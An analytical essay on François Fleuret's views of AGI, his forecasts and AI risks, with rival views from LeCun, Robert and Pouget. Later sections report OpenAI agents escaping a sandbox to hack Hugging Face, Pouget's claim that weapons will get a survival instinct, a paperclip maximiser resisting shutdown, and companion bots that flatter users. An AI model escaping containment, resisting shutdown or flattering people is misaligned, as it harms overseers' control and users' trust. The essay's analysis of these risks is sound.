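In July 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that LeCun had left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI, and still considered large language models a dead end.

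### AGI

Fleuret has not publicly given a date for AGI or defined it, though he has used the term in passing as another name for "human-level" AI. LeCun, the sceptic about language models, was more definite when he told his Geneva audience in 2024 that within a decade or two everyone would carry assistants more intelligent than people.

Fleuret has expressed doubt about whether language models are intelligent in the full sense. He said the specialists he talked to in 2023 were all so surprised by the new models that one might wonder whether they were entering a "collective delusion". People had announced full intelligence at every advance in the field, he said. "Are we there?" he asked, and answered only that the emergent properties were real. This seems to me his most revealing remark on the subject, because he was one of the surprised specialists himself.

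He does not appear to think machines face any limit in principle. He ended the *Le Temps* column by warning readers not to pretend that some kinds of information processing are beyond machines, and thought it would be wise to prepare. For him, the open question was how creative future systems would be in art and science.

When the *Campus* interviewer remarked that generative AI invents nothing, Fleuret agreed only up to a point. He cited AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone and rediscovered the openings humans play. He called an AI that invents a scientific theory one of the field's holy grails. Researchers, he said, could give an AI all the science available before 1915, including theories, astronomical observations and experimental results, and ask it for a theory. He said it would be "incredible" if it came up with something like Einstein's general relativity.

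This is the blozuf puzzle on a far larger scale. Like the invented words, the cut-off date is meant to keep the answer out of the training data. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft of the theory in 1913, with much of the mathematics in place, so a model trained on everything up to the end of 1914 would only have to complete it. A cut-off of 1910 would make the test much harder. Fleuret didn't call it a test for AGI, and a system could conceivably pass it and still be unable to clear a table.

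### The forecasts of 2023

Fleuret made few predictions, but three are specific enough to check. In January 2023 he wrote that nothing suggested a slowdown in the technology. He was right, at a time when many people thought ChatGPT was a passing novelty.

That summer he told *Nota* that he saw no technical obstacle to a ChatGPT that searched the web and cited its sources. Seeing it do this within, say, two years would surprise him far less than what it could already do. OpenAI added web search with links to sources in October 2024, well within that time. His prediction was a safe one, since Microsoft's Bing chatbot had been answering with web citations since February 2023.

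In the same interview, he predicted that it would be "more complicated" for AI to teach humanity things it doesn't know, as the computer Multivac does in Isaac Asimov's stories. In November 2026 Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpoge said he guided the model through the proof until it "began to leave me in awe" (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*).

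Taken literally, Fleuret's forecast was correct, since new knowledge was harder than web search and took about two years longer. But it arrived a little over three years after the interview, so anyone who read him as saying it was far off would have been badly wrong.

The proof also bears on his older question of whether language models reason. With the blozufs, a sceptic could say that the model had found a familiar story and changed the names. But Claude had no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis to imitate, and a proof has to hold at every step, so resembling other proofs is not enough. Alpoge guided Claude and shares the credit, but "quasi-reasoning" now looks too cautious a term for what the model contributed.

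General relativity would still be a different achievement. Riemann had stated his conjecture precisely, and mathematicians knew what would settle it. Einstein had to decide which question to ask and invent the concepts to answer it, and his answer had to agree with observations of Mercury and starlight.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, took the proof as a sign that superintelligence was on its way. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence, as reported in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026). That is a fair point about the physical world, but the proof is still evidence against LeCun's 2024 claim that language models cannot reason.

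## What dangers does he see, and where does he stand in the doom debate?

Fleuret has not said in any known text how likely he thinks it is that AI will wipe out humanity. When a magazine brought up the subject in 2023, he explained other people's fears clearly and said little about his own. The dangers he raises himself are mostly social: disappearing office jobs, media that nobody trusts, an arms race, and lonely people who withdraw into artificial friendships.

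### The paperclip maximiser

His fullest comments on existential risk are in a box beside his Nota interview. The magazine noted that many prominent people in the field were talking about an "existential threat", sometimes in connection with "alignment", and asked him what this was about.

Fleuret began by saying that the systems then coming into use strongly reminded him of scenarios people had been discussing for about twenty years, in which AI goes badly wrong, especially once it gains some autonomy or reaches human level. His example was Auto-GPT, a program released at the end of March 2023. A user gives it a goal, and it can then act through the internet or other software and write itself new instructions.

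He went on to explain alignment with the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment that he credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003. Someone tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. A person would take this to mean as many as is reasonable in the circumstances, but a computer might take it literally and destroy the entire universe to make paperclips. The fear, Fleuret said, is that an AI with the means to act on its own could wreak havoc, even with "good will", because it had not understood what the instruction meant. (The headline on the box, "Help, 'alignment' is turning us into paperclips", has this backwards. Alignment is what would prevent it.)

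The weak spot in this popular version of the argument is that a program clever enough to take the universe apart should also be clever enough to work out what a factory owner means by "as many as possible". People who take the risk seriously usually reply that understanding an instruction is different from acting on it. Engineers adjust a network until it scores well in training, rather than explaining the goal to it, and several different goals can lead to the same good scores. A system that ends up with the wrong goal may fully understand what its makers wanted and still do something else.

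Fleuret has described a small-scale version of this problem without calling it alignment. If all the cats in the training photographs are sitting on sofas, he told Monnet and Vos, a network may learn to recognise a sofa with some fur on it. He called this "simplicity bias" and said it is a recurring problem that engineers have to correct systematically. The network learns from examples rather than instructions, and here it has learned a rule that fits the examples but is still wrong.

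The sofa example is a better argument for worrying about alignment than the paperclip example, but it supports only the first step of the argument that AI will ruin the planet. One also has to assume that AI systems will become very capable and independent, and that nobody will notice the fault in time. Fleuret has said little about either assumption.

### Whose fears are these?

Little in the box is clearly Fleuret's own opinion. He asserts that the new systems resemble the old scenarios, but then switches to impersonal phrases such as "there is this fear" and "the fear is rather". Elsewhere in the interview he says "I" freely, for instance when he takes back his claim about planning. The impersonal wording is natural because the magazine had asked him to explain a debate, and an editor may also have shortened his answer. The box doesn't prove that he expects a paperclip catastrophe or that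 he finds the idea silly.

Fleuret said that the existential worries are about misuse, particularly for propaganda and disinformation, and not really of the *Terminator* kind. He imagined someone telling a program that they dislike a certain political movement, and that it should stop the movement from speaking whenever it appears online. People don't seriously believe, he said, that an AI will wake up one morning, decide that humanity is bad and eliminate it. His word for "people" was the French "on", which leaves it unclear whether he includes himself.

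This is an odd description of what people meant by existential risk in 2023. He is right that hatred plays no part in the usual scenarios. But the people who signed the extinction statement in May of that year compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war, and online propaganda is not a danger on that scale. Automated censorship could conceivably damage humanity's long-term future if a regime used it to stay in power permanently, but Fleuret doesn't make that argument. My best guess is that he had drifted from describing other people's fears to describing the danger he found most believable himself.

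Misuse was also the usual worry at the time. *Le Temps* printed Fleuret's January 2023 column on the same page as a short article about the ethics of text generators, which ChatGPT had written on request. The article listed fake news, disinformation and online bullying as risks.

In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from their sandbox, a closed environment for running programs safely, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) called this a concrete case of AI "going rogue", with behaviour that would count as criminal in a person. The incident is hard to classify as misuse. It is closer to Fleuret's account of an AI that acts on its own and does damage than to his propaganda example, though nobody would call its scale existential. His emphasis on misuse now looks too narrow, even though he had explained the danger of AI acting on its own moments before.

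### The harms on his own list

In *Il faut qu'on parle de ChatGPT*, Fleuret wrote that people should expect at least the automation of many white-collar jobs. He named writing, editing, analysis, teaching support, psychological support, illustration and graphic design, which had all seemed safe from an industrial revolution. People around him were already using ChatGPT to draft delicate emails. Most of the teachers he knew who had tried it said its answers would earn good or very good marks.

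He was less sure about other effects. He asked what would happen to written communication once everyone had a secretary that could instantly turn a few key points into a long, nuanced letter and could also summarise long letters. If both correspondents used one, no person would write or read the nuance in the letter.

A longer list comes from a lecture he gave when ChatGPT was still a recent development. Fleuret, in *Intelligence Artificielle, entre promesses et enjeux* (artificial intelligence, between promises and challenges), finished with six "legal and social problems":

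- legal liability
- intellectual property, both in the models and in what they produce
- the automation of white-collar jobs
- declining trust in the media
- imbalances between nations and "mega-corporations"
- militarisation and an arms race

He did not rank the items or, at least on the slide, explain them. The fifth is interesting because he now works for one of the largest of those corporations.

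Earlier in the lecture he showed examples of AI faults. A language model had completed a sentence about the best thing for a woman's career with "to be a housewife". An image classifier correctly recognised a photograph of a Weimaraner, a hunting dog, but labelled it a sundial after someone altered the pixels to mislead it. Such faults are easy to demonstrate and study, which may be partly why he talks about them more than about catastrophes that nobody has observed.

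Extinction is not among the six problems. The same slide lists "safety and interpretability" as a likely medium-term development, along with larger models and better handling of situations unlike the training data. So he expected work on safety to advance along with the systems, but three words are too few to show whether he thought it would advance fast enough.

The absence of extinction from the slide proves very little. A lecturer who considers extinction far-fetched would leave it out, but so might one who takes it seriously and prefers to teach what he can demonstrate. The slide lists legal and social problems, such as intellectual property and the media, and extinction would be out of place among them. He may also have discussed it aloud, or someone in the audience may have asked about it. The published questions in *Campus* are mostly about how the technology works, and none is about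 extinction. Avis d'expert‧e‧s mentions "challenges" in its title for his February 2025 broadcast, but that could mean almost anything.

No known source reproduces an argument on X between Fleuret and safety advocates or sceptics. Such an exchange would be more revealing, since his opponents could have pressed him for an answer.

### Artificial friends

Fleuret's most confident warning is about loneliness. In January 2023 he only asked what illusions and emotional bonds would develop between people and AIs that communicate. By December 2024 he was predicting that virtual friends, met through a console or a virtual reality headset, could take off spectacularly, and that somewhat isolated people would be able to create friends who were "wonderful, funny, subtle, touching".

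In the magazine's example, a Formula 1 fan could surround himself with companions who know everything about the sport but hide some of their knowledge so as not to humiliate him. Some people would find it very tempting to withdraw completely into this frictionless world. Fleuret said he was surprised that the public debate paid so little attention to the problem. "I guarantee" it will come, he told the magazine, and he compared it to the *hikikomori* in Japan, people who cut themselves off from the world, sometimes for years. According to the magazine, they number more than a million of Japan's 124 million people. At the same rate, Switzerland would have more than 70,000.

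The tone is very different from that of the paperclip box, because here he speaks in the first person and commits himself to a prediction. But he offers no data, and the comparison with Japan is limited because the *hikikomori* were there long before chatbots, so something else must have driven them indoors. It is also unclear which way the effect would run, since people might turn to artificial friends because they are already isolated, and for some of them a patient companion could be practice for human company. Fleuret's prediction holds only if artificial friends are so much easier to get along with that people stop bothering with real ones.

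That possibility is worth taking seriously because companies already train chatbots on human ratings, to give answers that people like. A companion that hides its knowledge to spare someone's feelings would be an extension of the same approach. It would harm the user by being as pleasant as its makers intended, without any misuse or malfunction. This makes the problem hard to regulate, because the people harmed would be happy with the product.

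### Thomas Robert: the danger is in how people talk about AI

Fleuret's column in *Le Temps* appeared beside one by Thomas Robert, an English teacher with a doctorate in philosophy. Robert thought the most pressing danger was the story AI's promoters tell about human beings, more than the progress of AI itself. He accused AI researchers of treating language as a code for conveying messages as directly as possible, and of reducing human experience to a predictable norm. In his view, language is an expression of the self and often has no clear message or practical purpose. He feared that the enthusiasts would persuade everyone that intelligence is just compiled knowledge, or creativity just the most probable answer. He saw this as a revival of the three-century-old theory that man is a machine.

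Much of this doesn't apply to Fleuret, who had written that language models merely imitate and had left open how creative they might become. It also slightly misdescribes ChatGPT, which doesn't always give the most probable answer.

Robert does have a point about letters. Fleuret only asked what would become of them, but in his example of a secretary that expands key points for the sender and condenses them again for the recipient, a letter is just a way to convey information. That is fine for a complaint to an insurance company, but in a letter of condolence the key points are the least important part, and the recipient mostly wants to know that somebody sat down and wrote it.

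Robert's argument is weaker as a ranking of dangers. Illustrators could still lose their jobs to a program, and automated propaganda could still spread widely, even if the public had a rich understanding of human creativity and a high regard for language.

### Alexandre Pouget: war will drive autonomous AI

In the same issue of *Campus*, the Geneva neuroscientist Pouget was much more alarmed than Fleuret. He compared the arrival of AI to the transition from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, and saw chatbots as a step towards autonomous agents with their own goals. He expected war to be the main driver of their development.

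His reasoning starts with Ukraine, where both sides were using thousands of drones. A country short of weapons and ammunition has good reason to put AI into its drones. Voters will pay for machines that fight if this keeps their children at home. Once one army has a system that can learn on the battlefield and outwit the enemy, the others have to build one too. Pouget doubted that governments would agree on ethical limits, since preliminary talks had never led to anything. He predicted that machines would eventually find, recognise and destroy targets by themselves, though he didn't know how many decades this would take. The magazine added two signs that this might not be so far off. An AI had briefly taken over the controls of an American F-16, and Destinus, a company founded in the Swiss town of Payerne, was planning a hypersonic drone with an AI pilot and air-to-air missiles.

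Pouget also thought that engineers would give such machines a "survival instinct", because a machine that values its own "life" lasts longer in combat. He called this technically feasible "and therefore inevitable", but that doesn't follow for every weapon. Many of the drones in Ukraine destroy their targets by crashing into them, and an army would not want one of those to hesitate. His argument works better for an expensive aircraft that should come home. A machine might also try to stay on without a built-in instinct. The paperclip maximiser would have a reason to avoid being switched off because it makes no paperclips while it is off.

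Fleuret touched on self-preservation only in passing, when he said in his *Campus* interview that users can promise ChatGPT a reward, or threaten to unplug it, to make it find a solution faster. He had just explained that some prompts work because of patterns in the training data, so he presumably thought the threat works for the same reason, not because the program wants to live.

Fleuret and Pouget may not disagree much about the arms race, since Fleuret had put it on his slide. Fleuret had also worked on the project about human control of security systems. Such research is most useful if armies will accept limits on what their machines are allowed to decide, and Pouget thought they would not.
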